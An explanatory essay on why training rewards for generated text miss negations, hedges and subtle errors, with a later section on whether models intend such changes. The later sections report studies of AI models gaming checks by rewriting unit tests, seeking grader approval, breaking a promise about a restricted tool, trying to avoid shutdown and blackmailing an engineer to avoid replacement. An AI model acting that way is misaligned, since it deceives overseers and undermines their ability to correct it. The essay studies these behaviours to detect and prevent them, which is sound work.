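| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim negated | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced with its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
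| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Pronoun's gender changed | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NegBLEURT penalises a negated claim almost as heavily as an empty output, which should usually outweigh better phrasing elsewhere in the answer. The training also made both scores more sensitive to opposites. But a wrong number still hardly changes either score, and shuffling words barely changes NegBLEURT's. Swapping two words left its score unchanged, so it would probably miss "Drug B outperformed drug A" when the reference says "Drug A outperformed drug B". Retraining may not have caused all of these weaknesses, because NegBLEURT started from a much smaller version of BLEURT than BLEURT-20.

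NegMPNet also became worse at some general tasks. On a broad benchmark, its score fell from 43.1 to 36.1 for retrieving relevant documents and from 43.7 to 38.5 for grouping texts by topic. Its agreement with human similarity ratings, which matters most for a reward, fell from 80.3 to 77.6.

Truong and colleagues used more varied examples. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 31,000 sentences, each with four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedge. Training then moved MPNet's vector for each sentence towards those of its hedged versions and away from those of negated ones. With q for the original sentence, h for a hedged version and N for a set of negated sentences, it minimised

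$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,h)}}{e^{\cos(q,h)}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{\cos(q,n)}}$$

The resulting encoder, HedgeMPNet, passed 40.6% of the tests that require matching two opposed queries with the right documents, compared with 8.1% for MPNet, 18.1% for NegMPNet and 25% for random guessing. It lost about as much as NegMPNet on general tasks, with its retrieval score falling to 35.8 and its agreement with human similarity ratings falling to 77.5.

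The training loss is lowest when the encoder places a hedged sentence as close as possible to the original, so the encoder learns to treat "The drug is possibly safe" as a match for "The drug is safe". Truong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of hedges that includes "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible", which can turn a claim into its denial. The encoder still registers some losses of certainty. Its cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real" was 0.58, compared with 0.72 for MPNet. A developer could penalise weaker hedges too by training on graded targets that place a hedged sentence between a paraphrase and a negation.

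Cao's method gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation and requires no retraining. Across eight encoders, a close paraphrase scored above a negated copy in 82% of cases, up from 77%. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell by only one point, and a developer can switch back to ordinary cosine for other tasks. On a harder test that combines negation with opposites, such as "not unsafe" for "safe", 200 training examples raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. But an encoder that ranks the negated copy first in 18% of cases would still often mislead training.

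### Entailment checks

In an entailment check, a model judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model can compare the words of both texts directly, which a cosine between two separately computed vectors cannot do. In Truong and colleagues' test with opposed queries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct read each query together with both documents and passed 74% of the time without extra training. It has about 70 times as many parameters as MPNet, so some of its advantage over MPNet may come from its size.

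*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) built evaluation metrics from entailment models. These were much harder to fool with altered facts than BERT-based similarity metrics. On standard benchmarks, the entailment metrics beat existing summarisation metrics but did worse than the best translation metrics. Combining them with existing metrics raised robustness by 15% to 30% and improved benchmark results.

The simplest way to add an entailment check to a reward is to set the reward to zero when the output contradicts the reference. The table applies this rule to the four drug answers whose ROUGE-L scores were 0.947, 0.947, 0.824 and 0.211. The numbers are GRPO advantages, and the last two columns show stricter versions of the check. The calculations assume that the check makes no mistakes and that the context establishes which drug "this drug" refers to.

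| Answer | Zero if it contradicts the reference | Zero unless entailment holds both ways | Two-way entailment worth 0.9, wording worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the new drug is **not** safe for children under five | −1.24 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| the new drug is **possibly** safe for children under five | +1.13 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| this drug is safe for children under five | +0.82 | +1.67 | +1.07 |
| children younger than five can take this medicine without harm | −0.71 | −0.14 | +0.93 |

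With the contradiction check, training discourages the reversed claim, but the hedged answer now ranks first because "possibly safe" doesn't contradict "safe" and shares more wording with the reference than either faithful answer does. A developer who added only this check might therefore end up with a model that weakens claims instead of reversing them.

The hedged answer fails the test of entailment in both directions, so its reward is zero. The faithful paraphrase passes but still has a negative advantage, because its reward is its ROUGE-L score of 0.211. Training would continue to favour the reference's phrasing over an equally accurate answer. In the last column, an answer gets 0.9 for two-way entailment and up to 0.1 for wording. Both faithful answers then have clearly positive advantages, and wording only affects which of them ranks higher.

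A check that tests entailment in only one direction can reward unwanted text even when its judgements are correct. For example, the reference might be "the new drug is safe for children under five". If the reference must entail the output, the model can write something vaguer, such as "there is a new drug". If the output must entail the reference, the model can add claims, as in "the new drug is safe for children under five and cures asthma".

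*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge model to write critiques of answers and rewarded it with such a one-way measure, the share of human critiques that its own critiques covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but worsened its benchmark results. The researchers then tried a measure that also counted how many of the model's critiques matched human ones. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, so the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

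*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter count to train a judge to list the differences between two answers. If the reference list has K items, a program keeps at most the first K of the judge's claims and matches each with no more than one item. A vague claim therefore can't earn credit for several items, and padding the list earns nothing. If the same rule were applied to long reports, claims beyond the limit would go unscored, so a caveat on the last page could withdraw the main claim without affecting the reward.

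Two-way entailment can also be too strict. Without the assumption about context, it would reject both faithful drug answers because neither mentions that the drug is new. It would reject nearly every summary too, so a developer checking summaries or long reports needs a list of claims that the text must preserve.

### Rewards for supported sentences

When there is no reference answer, developers can check each sentence against source documents instead. This is a common approach in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program finds relevant passages and a model uses them to answer a question. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied what models learn from such a reward. For an answer with n sentences, a checker model g estimates the probability that the passages P support each sentence yₛ. The reward is the share of sentences for which that probability is at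 least one half:

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[g(y_s,P)\ge \tfrac12\big]$$

A reversed claim earns nothing if the checker works. But copying from the passages is a safer way to earn reward than writing. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words lacked support 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that have support. Then

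$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

so copying more raises the reward even if the model's own sentences become no more accurate.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table gives the results on ASQA. The copying column shows the percentage of words in runs of at least five words copied from the passages. An empty sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how often the answers contain the expected facts.

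| Training | Reward | Copying | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

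GRPO alone brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers became much less useful. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became emptier. A direct penalty on copying led the model to refuse most questions. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of sampling new ones, also increased copying.

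One reason is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, GRPO raised the probability of 75.5% of those the model had written itself with proper support, but also of 72.0% of copied sentences and 58.8% of empty ones.

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. With cₛ for the share of the sentence's words that the model copied and q for the question, the credit is

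$$r_s=\mathbf 1\big[c_s<\tfrac12\big]\cdot\mathbf 1\big[g(y_s,q)<\tfrac12\big]\cdot\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{\ln g(y_s,P)}{\ln \tfrac12}\Big\}$$

A sentence gets no credit if the model copied at least half of it, if the question alone supports it, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise, its credit rises with the checker's confidence, from 0.26 at a probability of 0.6 to 0.85 at 0.9. Training compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group, including those from other answers, so a sentence without credit never gets a positive advantage.

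They tested this on four models and five question sets, using a judge not used in training. The share of self-written sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by a median of 46%. The models did not noticeably increase copying, empty sentences or refusals, or shorten their answers, in any of the 20 combinations. Human annotators compared answers to 250 questions and found that 24.8% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences lacked support, compared with 33.2% before training.

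The separate tests were necessary. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied an average of 33% of its words across the five sets, compared with 22% with the test. Without the test for empty sentences, its error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.5% on one set that Pham and colleagues had kept out of training.

Authored-Sentence Credit still has weaknesses. Its copying test compares only wording, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, though the trained models mostly wrote fewer close paraphrases than they did before training. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, and the judge preferred the starting model's refusals in those cases.

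These checks can miss changes of meaning mainly because a passage can support a sentence that claims less than the passage does. A passage stating that a drug is safe also supports "the drug may be safe", and the test for empty sentences may not reject that hedge. Because the credit rises with the checker's confidence, softening a doubtful claim could even earn more. Scoring each sentence separately also means that the model can omit a caveat without losing credit for the claim it qualifies. If the model reports that a drug is safe but leaves out the passage's exception for young children, that sentence can still earn full credit. Pham and colleagues didn't measure hedges or dropped caveats, so it is unknown whether training made their models produce either.

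### Reward models and subtle errors

A reward model trained on human preferences reads the whole answer and doesn't need a reference or source, so in principle it could detect any of these changes. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 such models on pairs of correct and subtly wrong answers. In one pair, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

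A longer version of the wrong answer, with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. In a GRPO group of these three answers, the correct one would have an advantage of −0.65, the short wrong one −0.76 and the long wrong one +1.41. The reward model correctly ranks the short wrong answer below the correct one, but the extra text raises the score by more than the one-word error lowers it.

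*RM-Bench* separates content from style by including each answer in a short, a detailed and a formatted version. The best-scoring reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, its accuracy fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

More recent reward models have improved unevenly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on the pairs in which style favours the wrong answer. Overall accuracy ranged from 44% to 69%. On factual errors in chat answers, the best model was right 55% of the time, and the other seven were each right less than a third of the time.

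*HARVE* also provides new pairs of answers that test whether reward models penalize missing hedges. Two New York lawyers wrote or revised questions and good answers on law and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. When the flaw was a missing qualification, one reward model chose the original answer 21% of the time and another 40%. The best of the eight models chose it 77% of the time. Training with the weakest of these models would reward overconfidence, and length doesn't explain their preference because the rewrites kept it the same.

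Liu, Bo and colleagues propose a way to repair reward models without retraining them. The models they study score an answer by multiplying its internal vector by a fixed vector of weights, w. They take examples where a flawed answer scored higher than a good one, estimate the directions in which the two answers' vectors differ, and subtract those directions from w. Average accuracy rose by 21 points on the kinds of flaw chosen for repair. They didn't train a policy on the edited reward models, so it is unclear whether the improvement would persist under optimisation.

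### Judges that explain their comparison

A judge model can write out a comparison before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained *RightDiff* to list the differences between two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, and base its criteria only on the material ones. During training, it gets a reward only if its verdict is correct, and the reward's size depends on how well its list of differences matches a reference list. This is meant to stop the judge from choosing the longer answer and inventing a reason afterwards.

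The version of *RightDiff* with eight billion parameters scored 76.1% on *RM-Bench*, the best result in the comparison. GPT-4o scored 72.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.0%, but both date from 2024, and the comparison doesn't include the leading models of 2026. On the chat questions with factual errors, *RightDiff* scored 73.1%, so it chose the wrong answer in more than a quarter of cases.

How well a judge handles small changes depends on the task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge answers to negated questions, including whether a model had merely repeated its answer to the original question. Luna's verdicts closely tracked those of people, which is encouraging for a developer who asks a strong model one narrow question about meaning. By contrast, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested judges on formal mathematical proofs with minimal errors. Scoring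 one proof at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was right in 52% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 40%. Newer models may do much better, but a small change in a long proof is probably harder to find than a repeated answer.

### When harmless rewording changes the score

A useful reward must respond to changes in meaning and stay steady when only the wording changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested the second property with 28 changes that should not affect how two answers rank, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. Many of these changes made leading reward models less accurate, sometimes worse than chance. On mathematics questions, swapping the format of the final answers alone reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

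Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If s is the human rating of answer y to prompt x, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, training minimised

$$\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with α usually set to 10. On difficult chat questions, rewording had lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 points, from 70.6% to 54.1%. It lowered the new model's by 8.7 points, from 66.4% to 57.7%. The new model was therefore less accurate on the original questions but more accurate on the reworded ones. A language model also preferred answers selected with the new reward model, in up to 59% of comparisons.

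This repair depends on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly guaranteed. If a paraphrase drops "may", the second term trains the reward model to ignore the difference. Some of the test changes may also alter the meaning. One deletes a random word and accepts the result if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7 under the Universal Sentence Encoder. That encoder barely distinguishes opposites, so deleting a "not" could easily pass.

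A reward can also miss errors even if its scores stay steady when text is reworded. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning. Paraphrasing or lengthening the reasoning changed most scores by less than 0.1. But many chains with invented steps kept high scores, and one model often failed to react when the researchers paired the reasoning with a different question.

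Judges of robot behaviour can have the opposite weakness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) gave models the same recording with differently worded instructions. In one test, models such as Llama 4 Scout switched between verdicts of success and failure for more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to score robot behaviour were much more consistent, including one with only four billion parameters. A larger general model therefore isn't necessarily a more reliable judge.

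### Testing a reward with minimal pairs

Each repair misses different changes, so a developer should test the complete reward on every kind of change that matters for the task. Minimal pairs, texts that differ in one small edit, work well for this. Each edit that changes the meaning should be compared with an edit of about the same size that keeps it. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the reward responded to the change in meaning or would respond to any change in wording.

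| Kind of change | Original | Altered text | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The drug is safe for children | The drug is **not** safe for children | The drug is **indeed** safe for children |
| Opposite | The drug is safe for children | The drug is **dangerous** for children | The drug is **harmless** for children |
| Swapped roles | Drug A outperformed drug B | Drug B outperformed drug A | Drug B did worse than drug A |
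| Altered number | The safe dose is 5 mg | The safe dose is **50** mg | The safe dose is **five** mg |
| Added hedge | The drug is safe for children | The drug is **possibly** safe for children | The drug is **indeed** safe for children |
| Dropped hedge | The drug may reduce pain | The drug **reduces** pain | The drug **might** reduce pain |
| Distant caveat | The drug is safe for children | Page 9 adds "This **doesn't apply** to children under five" | Page 9 adds "This **also applies** to children under five" |
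| Omission | The drug cured 80 patients and killed two | The drug cured 80 patients | The drug cured 80 patients **but** killed two |

The developer should make these edits in full-length outputs from the starting model and have people check that each one changes the meaning as intended. For each kind of change, the developer can then calculate

$$k=\frac{S_{\text{harmless}}-S_{\text{altered}}}{\sigma}$$

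where S is the total reward, including any penalties and second objectives, and σ is the typical standard deviation of the rewards in a GRPO group. If k is close to zero, training can hardly distinguish the altered text from the harmless one. For "not safe" and "indeed safe", ROUGE-L gives exactly zero. A negative value is worse, because the reward then favours the change. The average of k can hide failures, so the developer should also record how often the harmless version scores higher. Comparing the altered text with a free paraphrase gives a harder test, because the reward then has to value meaning over familiar wording.

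Passing these tests before training isn't enough, since the policy may learn to write texts unlike those in the test. The developer should regularly make new pairs from the policy's current outputs and recalculate k. A second check, kept out of the reward, should compare the outputs with the reference or source and count contradictions, added claims, omissions and changes in certainty. It should come from a different model family and pass the minimal-pair tests itself, so that it is less likely to miss the same errors as the reward.

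Pham and colleagues raised a warning if copying, empty sentences or refusals rose more than three percentage points above the starting model's level, or if answers fell below 85% of their original length. A developer could set similar limits for hedges and disclaimers. When a task depends on exact figures, a program can also compare the numbers in the output with those in the source.

People should read some outputs without seeing their scores. If they find no reversed claim in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one in about 95% of such samples. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need to read about 3,000 without finding one. When a reader finds a new kind of change, the developer can add examples of it to the reward's training data, but should keep some back for testing. Otherwise, a better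 result may show only that the reward has learned those examples.

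## Whether the model intends the change

A reader who finds "not safe" where the reference has "safe" may ask whether the model meant to reverse the claim. This question concerns only one of the three senses of intent, the model's own goals, if it has any. The reader can't tell from the altered text, because very different processes could produce the same sentence.

### Three readings of the same sentence

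Suppose a model trained on ROUGE-L to summarise medical studies ends up reversing more claims than before, while its scores stay high.

The change in meaning could be accidental, if training reinforced a stray "not" along with the rest of a high-scoring answer. In that case, nothing inside the model would mark the claim as altered. "Certainly!" probably spread by the same kind of accident during training on BLEU.

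The reversals could also come from a learned shortcut. The model might write phrases that usually match the reference without determining from the study whether the drug is safe. Its internal state would distinguish this shortcut from doing the task, and that distinction would influence what it writes. This would not require a plan that extends beyond the current task.

Or the model could write compliant-looking text to serve a standing aim, one it pursues across many tasks. The aim might be a high score itself, or something a high score helps it achieve, such as avoiding further retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats these as separate kinds of motive, either of which would fit the rewarded behaviour. The aim might also be to make readers believe something false.

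### Observations that would separate them

Selection alone can produce a model that reverses claims only where this barely affects the score, such as in long reports but not in one-sentence answers, because training removes the changes that lower the score and leaves the rest. This pattern is therefore not enough to show that the model intends the change, even if it looks calculated. A better test uses a new score that misses a kind of error that the training score did not miss. If the model has only a habit of adding "not", it would keep doing so under the new score. A model that represents what the score misses could start making the new kind of error.

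Changing the reward also needs care. Further training on a reward that checks claims would make reversals lose reward, so it should reduce them whatever their cause. It is more informative to change what the model has learned about the reward without rewarding or penalising any of its answers. The table gives the predictions, assuming that the model's standing aim is the score.

| Observation | Accident of selection | Learned shortcut | Standing aim |
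|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader now checks every claim | Reversals continue | Reversals fall on tasks like those in training | Reversals fall on unfamiliar tasks too |
| An unfamiliar task has a different blind spot | The model doesn't exploit it | The model exploits it if it resembles a known shortcut | The model often finds and exploits it |
| Researchers suppress an internal signal for "shortcut" | Little changes | Reversals fall | Reversals may fall, but the model may find other ways to score |

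If the model were trying to mislead readers, the reversals would favour one side, for instance by making a particular company's drugs look safer, and would continue even when they lowered its score. A second objective in the reward could produce the same bias, so a developer would have to rule that out before inferring intent.

These categories overlap, since a shortcut can apply broadly and an aim can be limited to certain tasks. In practice, the tests measure how widely a model's behaviour adapts to what it has learned about the score.

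### Internal signals of shortcuts and deception

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) looked for such signals in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with GRPO on programming problems and let them edit the function that ran the tests. A model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by replacing the tests with statements that always passed. Both models learned to replace the tests.

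To find an internal direction for a concept, Wu and Tang made 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. The sentences in a pair differed in the concept and as little else as possible. With $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the model's internal vectors for the two sentences in pair i, the direction is the average difference over N = 60 of the pairs:

$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^+-h_i^-\big)$$

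The inner product of d with the model's internal vector for an answer then measures how strongly the concept is active. Wu and Tang did this for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness" (awareness that an automated evaluator will check the output). Each direction correctly ordered all 20 remaining pairs.

The shortcut score rose together with the share of answers that rewrote the tests. It stayed flat in a comparison run where the models couldn't edit the tests. The other two scores tracked the behaviour less closely and consistently. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent the hack mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than deliberate strategy.

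This favours the shortcut reading, but the evidence is mostly correlational. There is also some causal evidence. When Wu and Tang removed the shortcut component from the models' internal vectors while the models wrote their training answers, the final hacking rate was 72.3% instead of 99.9% for Phi and 53.4% instead of 78.9% for Llama. They suppressed only the shortcut direction, so this doesn't show that suppressing deception would have done less. Rewriting a test function is also far more blatant than adding a "not", and larger models may represent it differently.

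The models began hacking successfully when honest solutions received too little reward. On a mixture of easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving the problems honestly, but the weaker Llama still returned to rewriting the tests. A summariser that can't work out the facts is in a similar position to Llama.

Results from a larger model are less reassuring. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They used a judge model to mark where its reasoning committed to a hack or declined one, then computed the direction in its activations from declining to hacking. The words most associated with this direction included "trick", "disguised" and "disguise", while those for the opposite direction included "confirm", "corroborate"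 and "correct". Steering the model away from hacking with directions found in code also reduced hacking on natural-language tasks, so the signal isn't specific to programming.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wu and Tang measured how well a general concept of deception tracks hacking, while Meek and colleagues asked which words resemble the difference between hacking and declining. A link with "disguise" might reflect an attempt to mislead, or only that a hard-coded answer looks like a real solution.

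The evidence most relevant to hedges and caveats is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5. It describes experiments on a different version of that model in coding environments where another model grades the answers. The researchers compared the model's internal vectors for "The Assistant is writing code:" with its vectors for versions adding that the Assistant is in training and will be graded, or that it is exploiting its judge. They then suppressed the difference while the model worked.

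Suppressing this "grader awareness" made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The last habit resembles the claims of compliance that some rubric-trained policies learned to make. Suppression also lowered the reward. Some of these habits therefore depended on the model's representation of a grader, which we wouldn't expect if they were only an accident of selection.

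The intervention mainly changed how the model presented its work and left the content of its solutions largely unchanged. Anthropic also found less grader awareness in transcripts from real use inside the company. But when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits declined while grader awareness fell only modestly, so other cues must contribute. They measured awareness mainly with a tool that translates internal vectors into short descriptions, and they caution that it can hallucinate.

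A developer might also check whether the model's internal state shows any doubt when it writes a particular hedge. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) find directions in a model's internal vectors that contrast words for doubt with words for certainty, and measure how strongly each token's vector points along them. The directions cover ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Shifting the vectors along these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions affect behaviour. If "possibly safe" often appears where this measure shows little doubt, the hedge probably has another source, such as a reward for hedging. Braun and colleagues tested the method on reasoning problems and have only preliminary results on reward hacking, so it would need validation for this use.

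### Changing what the model expects the grader to reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a model has a standing aim for reward. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information the model has absorbed that can guide its behaviour.

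They train two copies of a model on invented articles, textbooks and papers. One copy's documents state that the grader G rewards a feature f while another authority D, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents state the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

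It matters that the documents set the grader's preferences against those of another authority. If they said only that the grader likes a certain coding style, the model might adopt that style because it infers that users like it too, or because the documents keep mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

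In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without the tool. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. In tests of coding style, the gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority generally.

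These checkpoints come from a training run without safety training, so released models may behave differently. The test also can't show whether a model pursues the score for its own sake or to protect some other goal. It measures reward-seeking on particular kinds of task, and Højmark and colleagues assume that reward-seeking can vary with context.

Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking. A shorter account of the same study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to always skip difficult tests and never reasons about reward. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack illustrate the difference. One, based on gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points on a coding-style test, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the other, which was based on Kimi K2.5.

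The same method would work for the medical summariser. One copy would learn that the grader counts shared words while the developer wants every claim checked. The other would learn that the grader checks every claim while the developer wants shared words counted. If both copies then reverse 5% of claims, the most likely explanation is an accident of selection. If the first reverses 5% and the second 1%, but only in medical summaries, a learned shortcut fits better. A similar gap in translations and legal reports that the model never trained on would point to a standing aim.

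### What carries over from gaming a metric

If a model that games one score also misbehaves elsewhere, it has probably learned more than a verbal habit. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested for such misbehavior using tasks with scoring very close to surface-form rewards. In one task, the model is asked to write a thank-you note and told that its score depends on the number of phrases such as "grateful". *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) uses this task as an example.

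Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate answers that gamed the stated metric on over a thousand short, harmless tasks. The models then gamed new tasks. When they could choose a grader, they tended to pick a less knowledgeable one, and the reward functions they wrote for themselves were easy to maximise. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down, but not every model did.

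The models' preference for weak graders is the most informative result, because learning to fill a note with "grateful" doesn't directly teach a model to prefer such graders. The preference suggests that the models had learned something about getting high scores with little effort. But they learned by imitating gamed answers that the researchers supplied, so the study shows what can follow once a model games metrics. It doesn't establish whether training on a wording score would lead a model to start gaming them.

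Reinforcement learning gives more uneven results. Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for hacking in coding environments. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the same training raised the hacking rate of an ordinary gpt-oss-20b from 3% to 38%, and the models taught the rules also began to cheat. But on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, the models taught the rules still gamed the metric less than the ordinary model did. Models with a single aim of maximising scores would be expected to behave more uniformly.

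In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The models that had learned the rules gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The ordinary model did so for 34% of its harmful answers. A model's stated reasons may therefore rationalise behaviour that training has already reinforced, which makes them poor evidence of what it was trying to do. Penalising a model for stating an intention can also make it stop stating the intention but continue the behaviour.

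The link between reward hacking and broader misconduct became prominent in 2025, when Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack its coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They told the models about the possible hacks either in the prompt or through training documents.

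Most of the models learned to hack, but they didn't consistently misbehave in other ways. In the four runs where models learned hacking from documents alone, the overall rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. The documents increased misalignment in two models before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't account for all of the misalignment. With hints in both the documents and the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack but became less misaligned overall.

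Learning to hack rewards in one task can lead a model to misbehave more generally, but it often doesn't. A model that reverses claims in medical summaries might be honest in every other task, so a developer who found the reversals would learn little about the rest of its behaviour.

### Better answers without a changed disposition

The converse mistake is to assume that a model's aims have changed because it now gives the right answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in an attempt to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In each, the model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to replace it.

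Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training so close to the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

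Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and produced the best overall result on the audit. Two models that do equally well on a test can therefore behave differently elsewhere.

The two datasets differed in more than their distance from the test. A model had rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack a reward that encourages hacking.

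The same caution applies to training meant to stop a model from reversing claims. If a summariser trained on thousands of pairs like "safe" and "not safe" passes a test made of similar pairs, it may have learned to report findings accurately, or it may have learned only to be careful with negation in short sentences about drugs.

### Whether talk of intent explains anything

A sceptic could object that saying "the model intended it" adds nothing, because the starting model and the history of rewards already explain why the altered text became probable. Talk of intention may also mislead, since people readily attribute human motives to fluent text. The objection is right when the change is an accident of selection. For example, once we know that training amplified an existing tendency to write "Certainly!", there is no further question about what the model was trying to achieve.

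But two models can give the same answers in training and behave differently afterwards, and a description of their aims can predict the difference. For example, knowing that training rewarded finished tasks helps to explain why the late o3 checkpoint breaks promises, but not why it keeps them 91% of the time after training on documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The description "it does what it expects the grader to reward" predicts both results.

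The sceptic could point out, correctly, that a complete account of the model's internal computations would predict the same behaviour without mentioning aims. But nobody has such an account of a large model. Until someone does, describing the model as having aims is a useful summary of its behaviour. This description doesn't imply that the model is or isn't conscious.

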